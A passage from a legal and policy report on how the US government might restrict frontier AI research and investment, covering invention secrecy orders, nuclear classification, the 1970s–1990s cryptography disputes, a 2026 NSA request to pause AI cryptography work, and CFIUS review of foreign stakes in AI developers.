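The order would restrict the developer's conversations much more. Secrecy orders have typically let inventors discuss an invention with people who already knew about it, but not with anyone new, even an employee. The developer would need a permit to explain the method to a newly hired engineer, a cloud provider, an outside safety tester or a company that wanted to buy the business. It could not publish a paper about the method or describe it in any technical report on its next model. The Patent Office expects about 20 requests a year to disclose an invention or modify an order, and five to lift one.

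Withdrawing the application would not free the developer from a secrecy order, because the Patent Office has insisted that an order covers an invention even after the inventor abandons the application, a position the House committee criticized. But an order would protect very little if the developer had already published the method, as AI researchers often do with new work. The Patent Office tries to dissuade agencies from requesting secrecy orders for inventions that are already public.

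A competitor might also discover the same method independently. The act punishes only people who know of an order, so a competitor that didn't know of it could publish the method in full.

### Companies that never apply

A developer can avoid the Invention Secrecy Act by keeping its methods as trade secrets, because government agencies can inspect and suppress an invention under the act only if someone files a patent application. Even a developer that files one would not normally disclose its model weights, since the application only explains how the invention works.

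Frontier developers have good commercial reasons to keep their methods secret. A patent would disclose the method to competitors, and the developer would struggle to detect its use inside a private data center. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* cites attorneys who say that other intellectual property protection for AI is relatively thin, so companies are suing competitors and former employees over trade secrets.

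Companies still patent a great deal of AI. *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (Esfandiari, 2026) reports that the annual count of worldwide grants topped 100,000 for the first time. But an applicant can patent a product feature while keeping its best training methods secret. If agencies began issuing many secrecy orders on AI inventions, developers would have another reason to stop applying, and the government would learn less about new methods.

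A company that keeps its methods secret already does much of what a secrecy order would require. But without an order, it could still decide to publish a method or explain it to a business partner, and officials could not object under the Invention Secrecy Act.

### What the government can classify

Officials use classification to mark information as secret and limit who may see it. For most subjects, classification rests on an executive order and applies only to information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce on its behalf. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* defines government information in the same way. President Jimmy Carter's 1978 order barred officials from classifying the results of private research unless the work drew on classified information or the government acquired a proprietary interest in the results.

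The limit has a practical reason. According to a guide to classification in the FAS online library, classifying information that the government cannot control will not stop its spread. The guide's examples include published information and the view of a facility from a public place.

A frontier developer's privately funded research falls outside the classification system, even if officials consider it dangerous. Investors have claimed that Biden administration officials talked about classifying areas of AI research, but existing law gave officials no clear way to classify purely private work.

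Officials can bring some AI work into the classification system by agreement. They can classify research that the government pays for, and a developer that accepts a classified contract must protect what it learns under it. They can also classify the results of their own tests on a company's model, though this would not make the model itself classified.

The meaning of "control" is open to some argument. The FAS guide notes that control can come from a contract or from a statute such as the Invention Secrecy Act. A government lawyer might argue that export law also gives officials enough control, but that reading would let officials classify almost any technology they regulate.

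### Private research and nuclear secrets

The Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to generate energy. People often call this data "born classified" because it is restricted without an official having to examine or mark it first. It stays restricted until the government removes it from the category.

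The government has applied the act to private research at least twice. Silex Systems, an Australian company, began developing a way to enrich uranium with lasers in 1992, and the American company USEC later bought rights to the process. In June 2001 the Energy Secretary classified parts of it, according to the Department of Energy's *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* (2001). Secrecy News (2001) reported that the owners did not object. An Energy Department official later told the Federation of American Scientists of at least one other case, which involved a similar laser technology.

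The department has been more selective than the phrase "born classified" suggests. After public interest groups objected to the idea of private secrets, it adopted a rule in 1998 that only the secretary or deputy secretary may classify privately generated information. *Privately generated restricted data*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires that official to decide personally and in writing, and requires the department to publish a notice. The department has let researchers work openly on most new methods of separating isotopes until a method shows a reasonable chance of producing useful quantities of nuclear material.

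The Atomic Energy Act covers a small part of what AI models can do. If a chatbot wrote a working design for a hydrogen bomb, the design could be Restricted Data even if no official had seen it. That might let the government claim authority over such answers, and perhaps over a model that reliably produced them, but not over AI research in general. The Institute for Law & AI ranks the act among the less promising existing legal authorities for overseeing frontier models.

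### United States v. Progressive

In 1979 a political magazine, *The Progressive*, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and used public sources and interviews. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication, arguing that the article was more accurate and complete than anything in print, and that the information was restricted even if Morland had worked it out alone. The magazine replied that the Atomic Energy Act was unconstitutionally vague and restricted far more speech than necessary.

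Judge Robert Warren barred publication in March. His order was a prior restraint, which stops speech in advance instead of punishing it afterward, and American courts very rarely allow one. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren thought a hydrogen bomb was different because wrongly allowing publication could contribute to nuclear war. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but believed it could help a medium-sized country build the weapon sooner. He also held that the act was neither vague nor overbroad.

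No higher court ruled on the decision. In September, while the magazine's appeal was pending, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case because it had nothing left to protect. The House Committee on Government Operations concluded that Warren's ruling had never become final and that its value as a precedent was unclear. Warren did not directly address whether information can be born classified, though the committee thought one could read his ruling as tacitly accepting that it can.

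The lawsuit also damaged the secrecy it was meant to protect. In a public affidavit, Defense Secretary Harold Brown said that the article correctly described, in general, how the weapon worked. A suit to suppress a new training method would have the same problem, because every competitor would learn from it that the method was worth finding.

Energy Department officials still told Congress that the law had served them well. Representative Paul McCloskey asked Eric Fygi, the department's deputy general counsel, whether its key weapon was "the threat of use of the law rather than the law itself". Fygi replied that this might very well be true, but denied that it was a deliberate policy. By dropping the case, the government had kept a power that an appeals court might have struck down, and publishers still had to take it into account.

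### Could Congress pass a similar law for AI?

A rule that made some AI research secret from its creation would need a new statute. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the Atomic Energy Act as a reasonable model, but warns that courts would see such a rule as a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, a test from the Pentagon Papers case.

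The government could make a good case that the harm would be irreparable, since nobody can recall a method once researchers around the world have read about it. It could also cite the decision of American scientists in 1940 not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Keeping the result secret may therefore have slowed the German program considerably. But the American scientists withheld it voluntarily, so the example supports secrecy more than it supports the use of compulsion.

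Immediate harm would be much harder to prove, because a paper on efficient training can cause harm only after someone obtains the chips, trains a model and misuses it. Warren stopped publication of Morland's article even though readers would also have needed an atomic bomb and a large industrial program to build the weapon. But an AI law would be much broader than his ruling, which concerned a single article about a weapon that could destroy cities. It would cover a whole field, including work that might never contribute to a weapon.

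Vagueness is another serious objection. Physicists usually know when they are designing a bomb, but the same improvement in AI training might help a model read medical scans or break into computer networks. If the law made dangerous AI research secret from the moment it was created, researchers might have to guess whether they could legally discuss a new result. Many would keep quiet about harmless work to be safe.

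The strength of the First Amendment objection would also depend on what the law restricted. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic research and probably algorithms, but not model weights. They think commercial research might receive less protection than academic work. A law against releasing certain weights would therefore be more likely to survive a challenge than one against publishing ideas. Mark and Scher also expect courts to be more receptive to a licensing system for models if it had adequate procedural safeguards.

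During the *Progressive* affair, four scientists at Argonne National Laboratory also raised a democratic objection, warning that officials who classify information selectively can deprive citizens of what they need to judge public policy. This danger would be acute for AI because research on how models deceive people or escape safeguards can help attackers but is also some of the best evidence for deciding how to regulate developers.

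A company might also demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes. The Supreme Court has recognized trade secrets as property. The company's claim would be weak if the government banned only publication of the secret, since the company could still profit from the method, but much stronger if the government banned using or selling the method.

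Congress could reduce these problems by listing narrow categories of restricted information, requiring a senior official to justify each restriction in writing, and making the government defend it promptly in court. Enforcement would still be difficult. In 1979, publication by a single newspaper ended the government's case. Today many companies and universities work on the same AI problems, and an American secrecy law could not stop the foreign ones from publishing.

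## The conflicts over cryptography as a precedent

The US government's longest struggle to control privately produced knowledge was over cryptography, the mathematics of making and breaking codes. Until the 1970s, most American experts worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over a tapped line. Businesses and private citizens could soon encrypt messages without the government's help.

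Officials spent the next forty years trying to regain control. They rarely won a formal contest, but they kept strong encryption out of many products for years, often without court approval.

### Warnings and secrecy orders in the 1970s

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, the professional society that published much of the new research on cryptography. He warned that authors might need licenses to present cryptography papers at international meetings, because the arms-export regulations covered technical data about encryption as well as encryption machines. Meyer worked for the NSA but wrote as a private member of the society, and the agency said he had acted on his own.

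The society still held a symposium at Cornell University in October, but the letter made researchers and their universities more cautious. Hellman had wanted two students, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, to present their joint work. Stanford's lawyer thought the talks were legal but worried about defending students in a prosecution, so Hellman spoke while they stood beside him. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the inventors of the RSA encryption method stopped mailing out their paper for several months while lawyers studied the legal question.

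The government prosecuted nobody. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that the licensing rules were unconstitutional where they stopped private scientists from disclosing their own ideas. The rules remained in effect, so researchers in 1979 still faced the threat of prosecution, even though the government's own lawyers doubted they could defend the rules.

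The NSA also turned to invention secrecy orders. In April 1978 Carl Nicolai, a Seattle inventor, received one for a cheap voice scrambler he had designed with three partners for telephones and citizens' band radios. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received another after applying for a patent on an encryption device. Both men took their cases to the press, and Davida's chancellor protested on his behalf. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October, before a judge had considered either.

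The Army also failed in 1987, when it requested a secrecy order on a method of proving identity that Adi Shamir and two colleagues in Israel had already described publicly. The Patent Office soon withdrew the order, reportedly after the NSA intervened.

### Inman's voluntary review

Vice Admiral Bobby Inman became director of the NSA the same month Meyer wrote his letter. In a 1979 speech, he warned that unrestricted publication could harm national security and raised the possibility of new legal controls. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, then set up a study group made up of academics and the NSA's general counsel.

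In 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send their papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could ask for changes and explain why. An advisory committee would consider disputes, but an author who disagreed with the result could still publish. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought that even voluntary restraint would damage the field.

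Some researchers sent in papers and others ignored the scheme. The NSA seldom asked for changes, and academic cryptography grew quickly during the 1980s. The review's effect is hard to judge. Authors may have left out sensitive results before submitting their papers, and the scheme probably made a restrictive law less likely by giving both sides an alternative.

The NSA had more influence over research when it could get involved early. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA, that the NSA wanted to fund part of his research. Adleman refused because he feared that accepting the agency's money would give it control over his results. The foundation eventually funded the work itself, but a less prominent researcher might have accepted the NSA's money.

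IBM cooperated with the NSA in the 1970s when it designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in 1977 and banks used for decades. The NSA persuaded the company that a short key was enough. IBM's researchers also discovered a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and designed DES to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the technique secret. Academics published it in 1990, about sixteen years after IBM found it.

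### Weak encryption for export

In the early 1990s the State Department still listed encryption as a munition. A company could sell strong encryption freely inside the United States but needed a license to export it, and the NSA advised on whether to grant one. In 1992 the government agreed to quickly approve exports of mass-market software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits.

Key length matters because each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion DES keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take the following times, and finding the right one would take half as long on average.

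| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits (early export limit) | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits (DES) | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.3 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

Netscape, which made the leading web browser, produced a version with 128-bit encryption keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, broke one of the 40-bit keys in eight days with about 120 ordinary workstations. The export version might stop a casual thief, but it offered no protection against an intelligence agency.

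Under an unusual bargain in 1996, Lotus, a software company owned by IBM, gave foreign customers of its Notes program 64-bit keys but let the NSA read 24 of the bits. The program encrypted those 24 bits for the NSA and attached them to each message. At the speeds in the table, the NSA could search for the remaining 40 bits in 12 seconds, while a criminal would need 6.5 years to search for all 64.

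### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would give Americans strong encryption while preserving access for the police. Each chip would have its own secret key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. During a call, the chip would send a short data field containing the key for that call, locked with the chip's secret key. Under this system, called key escrow, investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves of the secret key and unlock the call's key.

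The administration had no statute that could make anyone buy the Clipper chip. It relied on federal purchasing, a government standard and easier export approval, and it persuaded AT&T to put the chip into a secure telephone. Most other companies and security researchers opposed the plan, and few people outside the government bought the phones.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around the escrow. The receiving chip checked the data field with a 16-bit checksum, so about one random field in 65,536 would pass. Blaze could produce a fake field that passed in about 42 minutes on average. The two parties could then use Clipper's encryption without investigators recovering anything. The administration eventually gave up on the chip. *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro 2026), a commentary for a technology policy think tank, treats Blaze's discovery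 as proof that government safeguards can create new weaknesses. The flaw embarrassed the government, but engineers could have fixed it with a longer checksum, and the lack of willing buyers was a deeper problem.

### Zimmermann and the code-as-speech cases

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in June 1991. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had exported a munition without a license, an offense punishable by prison. He hired lawyers and kept working on the program. MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export even though the same text on a disk needed a license. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without filing charges or explaining why.

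In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and officials told him he needed a license. He sued in 1995 to challenge the rules. Mark and Scher quote his argument that he was "not free to teach the Snuffle algorithm". A federal district judge in California ruled in his favor, and in May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely to one another. It therefore held that a licensing system that gave officials almost unlimited discretion over such code was an unlawful prior restraint.

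The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing took place. Mark and Scher correctly note that *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. The panel left open whether object code is speech, because Bernstein's case concerned only source code, but Mark and Scher mistakenly write that the court denied that object code is speech.

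Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The government let him export a printed chapter containing such code but required a license for the electronic version. He lost in district court in 1998. In April 2000 a second appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court also accepted that the government may regulate what code does if it has a strong enough reason, and it sent the case back because the export rules had changed. Neither case produced a final ruling on how far the government may control encryption software.

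### Why the rules loosened

In November 1996 President Bill Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's export controls. His administration let companies export 56-bit encryption products for two years if they promised to develop systems that would let the authorities recover keys.

That bargain collapsed as online commerce grew. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption, and a 1999 survey by researchers at George Washington University counted 805 products from 35 countries. By then, more than half the members of the House had cosponsored a bill to loosen export controls on encryption. In January 2000 the Commerce Department let companies sell encryption with keys of any length to most foreign customers after a one-time technical review. Anyone who published encryption source code only had to notify the government.

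The *Bernstein* ruling added pressure, but commercial competition and Congress probably added more. The courts alone would have taken years longer, and the government might have won the rehearing.

### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015, a married couple murdered 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) recovered an iPhone that one of them had used for work but could not try passcodes freely, because the phone imposed delays and might erase its data after ten wrong attempts. On February 16, 2016, a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable its passcode protections. Without those protections, testing all 10,000 four-digit codes at 80 milliseconds each would take about 13 minutes.

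The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their work. Apple refused to comply and asked the judge to cancel the order. It argued that Congress had never authorized such a demand, that the software would endanger other customers, and that forcing its engineers to write code violated the First Amendment. Two weeks after the order, a judge in Brooklyn rejected a similar government request in a drug case.

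The FBI withdrew its demand on March 28, after an outside company found a way into the phone. Apple never wrote the software, but it never got a ruling that the government couldn't make it do so. Apple had enough money and public support to wait for a hearing, while Nicolai, an inventor with three partners, had been in a much weaker position.

### Influence that outlasted the formal defeats

Many programs and servers kept supporting the weak export versions of encryption after the government dropped the restriction in 2000. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick modern browsers into using the old short keys, so the restriction was still making Americans less secure.

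Officials also used less visible methods than licensing. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 showed that the NSA had secretly tried to weaken encryption, partly by influencing a government standard for generating keys. Companies that built the standard's algorithm into their products had received no order they could challenge. According to Castro, the scandal damaged confidence in the government's role in standards, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology withdrew the algorithm.

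Even Apple may have made a concession after 2016. Reuters reported in 2020 that the company had dropped a plan to fully encrypt iPhone backups after the FBI complained, though Reuters could not determine exactly why. Apple introduced the feature in 2022.

The government's informal influence was strongest when companies had something to lose. Software makers needed export approval, so they accepted short encryption keys without resisting. The most stubborn opponents were academics and individual programmers, who had little business to protect.

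### How well the comparison fits AI

Zimmermann could write PGP on a home computer, and anyone who received a copy could run it, so the government had no factory to inspect or shipment to stop. A frontier developer needs a data center with tens of thousands of advanced chips. Officials can find a site that large and pressure its chip supplier, power company or cloud provider. The failure of the 1990s controls is therefore poor evidence that the government could not control frontier training.

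Once a model is trained and its weights are published, anyone can copy them, as people copied encryption software, though running a very large model takes expensive equipment. Training methods spread even more easily, since a researcher can explain a good one in a short paper. The cryptography conflicts suggest that a government trying to control AI would do better to target data centers than ideas or released models.

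*Bernstein* and *Junger* also protect AI developers less than their reputation implies. Both courts cared that people read and write source code to communicate. That reasoning applies to a developer's training code but not to model weights, which people can't read. A developer could still challenge a restriction on releasing weights on free speech grounds, but would need arguments beyond those in the two cases.

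The government also has fewer companies to deal with than it did in the 1990s. Encryption then came from hundreds of suppliers around the world, and suppressing one product only helped another. A handful of companies lead American AI, so officials can negotiate with all of them in a week. Each company also has much at stake in government contracts, export decisions and permission to hire foreign staff. But these companies are far richer than Nicolai or Zimmermann, and can afford to resist as Apple did.

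Foreign competition limits American control over both encryption and AI, but to different degrees. A few skilled people abroad could write good encryption. Catching up with a frontier model takes chips whose export the United States restricts, although Chinese developers are only months behind.

### The 2026 request to pause cryptography research

The NSA had a new reason to worry about private cryptography in 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the agency and a Commerce Department testing center that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration responded by asking the companies to pause that work, as VandeHei reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026). The discussions had begun in the summer and stayed secret for months.

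VandeHei could not establish whether every company agreed. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reports that two anonymous sources told Reuters all three had agreed. The sources said that Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

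The companies did not mention a pause. They defended their testing as a way to give defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it. The companies may have been signaling disagreement with the NSA while doing what it asked.

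Three days later the agency said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It described its work with the companies as protection against foreign spies. But it did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). The separate news reports make the request fairly well established, though how far the companies complied is less certain.

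In both this arrangement and Inman's, the NSA sought cooperation without publicly invoking any law, but this one is much more demanding. Inman asked to see finished papers, and authors could publish over his objections. In 2026 the agency reportedly asked companies to stop the research itself. Inman's scheme also came from a public study group that included one of his sharpest critics, and it had a committee for disputes. People outside the 2026 discussions could not object to the request because they did not know about it. IBM's silence about differential cryptanalysis may be the closer precedent.

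The NSA was also considering firmer rules, which according to Geo News included requiring security clearances for sensitive AI cryptography work, limiting what commercial users could do, and letting the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether the government meant to make these proposals formal requirements or who would enforce them. A clearance requirement would be especially hard to impose on purely private research. The government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and AI companies employ many foreign researchers, some of whom might lose access to their own work, according to one source.

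Industry leaders have been much friendlier to these restrictions than their predecessors were to the controls of the 1990s. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in a podcast that the government should decide who sees such work and when. *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026) reports that Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, proposed reserving certain dangerous AI capabilities, including the ability to break encryption, for government institutions and national laboratories.

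The companies' interests explain much of the difference. In the 1990s companies wanted to sell strong encryption, and export controls lost them customers. AI companies do not sell new attacks on encryption, and they depend on the same encryption to protect their own systems. Pausing research on such attacks means giving up some scientific progress but very little revenue. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence of whether they would accept a pause in training their main models. It also does not show that they feared punishment, although the export order against Anthropic in June had given all of them a reason to take official requests seriously.

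The restrictions already affect people outside the companies. In December Anthropic banned customers from using Claude to develop new methods of breaking widely used cryptography. It estimated that the change would affect less than 0.006 percent of sessions on its Opus models but conceded that its safeguards might also block some legitimate work in number theory and the design of new encryption. Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, fears that such limits could give the NSA the control over independent research that the agency has sought for half a century.

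That outcome is still some way off. Researchers can use less restricted models, including Chinese ones, and the security expert Christopher Soghoian, quoted by Geo News, predicts that foreign companies will do the work that Americans cannot. But Grubbs points out that in 1981 a professor who rejected Inman's review could carry on with pencil and paper and lose nothing, whereas today the same professor may depend on a tool that a few companies control and can withdraw without a government order that anyone could challenge in court.

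## Control over investment

A frontier developer can do without patents and refuse defense contracts, but it needs a great deal of outside money to train its next model. OpenAI reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that when Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it had raised $141 billion, held $131 billion and had committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) reported that future leases on computing power and infrastructure alone came to $417 billion. Anthropic's cash covered about a sixth of its computing commitments, so the rest would have to come from customers, lenders or new investors.

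Few investors can invest as much as AI developers want, and some of those that can are owned by foreign states. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, for example, has $524 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investment in American companies, and newer rules restrict American investment in Chinese companies.

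### Which foreign stakes CFIUS can review

The Treasury Department chairs the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), whose other members include the State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments. President Gerald Ford created the committee by executive order in 1975. Its authority now comes from section 721 of the DPA, one of the few sections that do not expire with the rest of the act.

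Until 2018 the committee could review only investments that might give a foreigner control of an American business. As the Institute for Law & AI recounts, a Pentagon report warned that Chinese investors were avoiding review by buying minority stakes in start-ups working on AI and other critical technologies. Congress responded with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018, which let the committee review some investments that don't give the investor control.

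Under Treasury's rules, a foreign investor's small stake in an American company is subject to review if the company works with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and the investor also gets some access or influence. That could be a board seat, the right to observe board meetings, nonpublic technical information or a say in important decisions about the technology. For example, a foreign fund that buys 1 percent of such a company and sends an observer to its board is subject to review, while a fund that buys 5 percent and receives only financial returns usually is not.

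The rules define critical technology mostly by reference to export-control lists, which do not cover AI as a whole. The Institute says that President Biden identified AI as a critical technology in a September 2022 order, but that order set out risks for the committee to consider and did not change the definition. A leading developer would still struggle to show that it fell outside all three categories, since millions of people tell chatbots about their health and finances.

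### From filing to prohibition

Filing is voluntary for most deals, but companies must file for some investments in critical technology and for some large stakes bought by investors that a foreign government substantially owns. Others often file anyway because clearance gives a "safe harbor" that normally protects the deal from another review. If companies don't file, the committee can open a case itself, even after the deal has closed. According to the CFIUS annual report for 2025, the committee identified thousands of deals that might have needed a filing, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested a filing for nine.

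The parties can submit either a full notice or a short declaration, which the committee must answer within 30 days. A notice starts a 45-day review, which the committee can follow with a 45-day investigation. If the committee finds a risk that no conditions would resolve, it can refer the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide. The process can take 105 days, or longer if the parties withdraw and refile to gain time for negotiation. Parties withdrew 61 of the notices filed in 2025 and refiled 51 of them that year or the next. Lapses in government funding also paused the deadlines for active cases for more than 120 days in total.

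A company spending $1 billion a month would spend about $3.5 billion during a 105-day wait, so a slow review can be costly even if it ends in approval. But most cases move faster, and the committee cleared 67 percent of 2025 transactions in the first review period, not counting the funding lapses. Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm, notes that the number of deals the committee effectively blocked rose in 2025. In seven cases the parties abandoned the deal because the committee found no adequate safeguards or because they rejected its terms. The president prohibited two deals.

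The president can forbid a purchase or order an investor to sell, and the statute bars courts from reviewing that decision, though they can still review the procedure behind it. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled on an order requiring Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. It held that the government should first have let Ralls see and rebut the unclassified evidence against it.

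The Institute counts six prohibitions between 2012 and its survey, three of them involving semiconductor companies. It says Chinese investors were behind all six blocked deals, but Broadcom was based in Singapore when Trump stopped it from buying the American chip designer Qualcomm in 2018. The committee feared that Broadcom would cut Qualcomm's research spending and let China's Huawei take the lead in mobile networks. By the same reasoning, the committee might object to a foreign buyer that planned to slow a frontier developer's research.

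### Conditions on a deal

The committee can also approve a deal on conditions, usually set out in a negotiated agreement. Its 2025 report lists restrictions on sharing trade secrets, limits on who may enter a facility, and requirements to keep equipment in the United States or appoint a government-approved security officer. A company may also have to guarantee supplies to the government for a set period or consult officials before making certain decisions.

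CFIUS used such agreements to clear 15 of the 207 notices filed in 2025, and at the end of the year it was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Its agencies made 40 site visits during the year.

In January 2025 Biden prohibited Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel. Trump ordered a new review and approved the purchase in June, after the companies agreed to give the government a "golden share" that lets the president veto decisions such as moving U.S. Steel's headquarters or transferring production abroad. An AI developer that wanted a large foreign investment could face similar conditions, such as keeping its computing clusters in the United States or giving the military guaranteed access to its models.

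Section 721 requires the conditions to address a risk that arises from the transaction, which gives the developer a legal objection to unrelated ones. Officials could easily defend a condition that kept a foreign shareholder away from model weights. They would have more trouble defending one that made the company remove its usage restrictions for the Pentagon, since those restrictions have nothing to do with the shareholder. But a company that needed the money quickly might accept such a condition without challenging it.

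### The forced sale at Rain AI

In 2022 Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the investment arm of Saudi Arabia's state oil company Aramco, was a lead investor in a $25 million funding round for Rain AI. This California start-up designed chips that imitate some features of the brain, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had backed it personally. Bloomberg's *US Compels Saudi Fund to Exit AI Chip Startup Backed by Altman* (November 30, 2023) reported that CFIUS had told Prosperity7 to undo its investment. The fund sold its shares to Grep VC, a Silicon Valley investor.

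If Bloomberg's unnamed sources are right, the committee acted in this case. The committee would not comment, and neither Altman nor the companies answered Bloomberg's questions. The article gives no exact date for the instruction. It describes growing American concern about Gulf funds with close ties to China, where Aramco had invested billions of dollars.

The sale hurt Prosperity7 more than Rain, which kept the $25 million because another investor bought the fund's shares. It also gave people raising Gulf money for AI evidence that CFIUS would undo a small deal after it had closed. They included Altman, who had traveled to the Middle East to raise funds for a much larger chip venture.

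### The sale of FTX's Anthropic shares

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in 2022, owned about 8 percent of Anthropic, which it had bought for $500 million. In March 2024 its administrators were looking for buyers for the stake. Anthropic had ruled out Saudi investors, with its executives citing national security, according to a CNBC report summarized in The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake but Saudi buyers left out*. Anthropic's founders were not running the sale but had the right to reject buyers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*.

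The administrators then arranged to sell most of the stake for $884 million. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* reports that the largest buyer, at nearly $500 million or more than half the total, was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which is associated with Mubadala, a state fund of the Gulf emirate of Abu Dhabi.

Neither the CNBC story nor the later reports mention any CFIUS action. Anthropic may have expected a review, especially since the Rain AI story had appeared less than four months earlier, but its executives may also have had their own security reasons for refusing Saudi money. The shares reportedly carried no voting rights, so a Saudi buyer might not have needed the committee's approval. The sale to ATIC shows that Anthropic's objection did not extend to every Gulf state.

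### Microsoft and G42

Microsoft announced in April 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud. CFIUS had no jurisdiction, because an American company was buying a stake in a foreign one.

Other parts of the government were heavily involved. G42 had faced scrutiny over alleged ties to blacklisted Chinese companies, and it reached an understanding with BIS in 2023, according to AJOT's *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in UAE's G42 in Pivot From China*. Bloomberg (2024) quoted Smith as saying that Microsoft "got strong encouragement from the US government". Nover's *Biden, Microsoft, and the United Arab Emirates* quotes the New York Times as saying that the Biden administration "largely orchestrated" the deal.

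Microsoft (2024) said that it and G42 had signed a binding agreement on security and responsible AI, developed in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. Lim (2024) reports that the White House welcomed Microsoft's investment because it pushed Huawei out of G42. The US government's leverage over G42 came mainly from export licenses for American chips. The investment then allowed an American company to monitor from the inside whether G42 kept its promises.

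### Gulf investors in the leading developers

By the end of 2025, Gulf funds had bought stakes in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The most frequent investor was MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology fund founded by Mubadala and G42. The table shows the total raised in each funding round, and most of that money came from other investors.

| Date | Developer | Whole round | Gulf investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | MGX |
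| December 2024 | xAI | $6 billion | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority, Oman Investment Authority, Kingdom Holding of Saudi Arabia |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | Qatar Investment Authority |
| January 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority |
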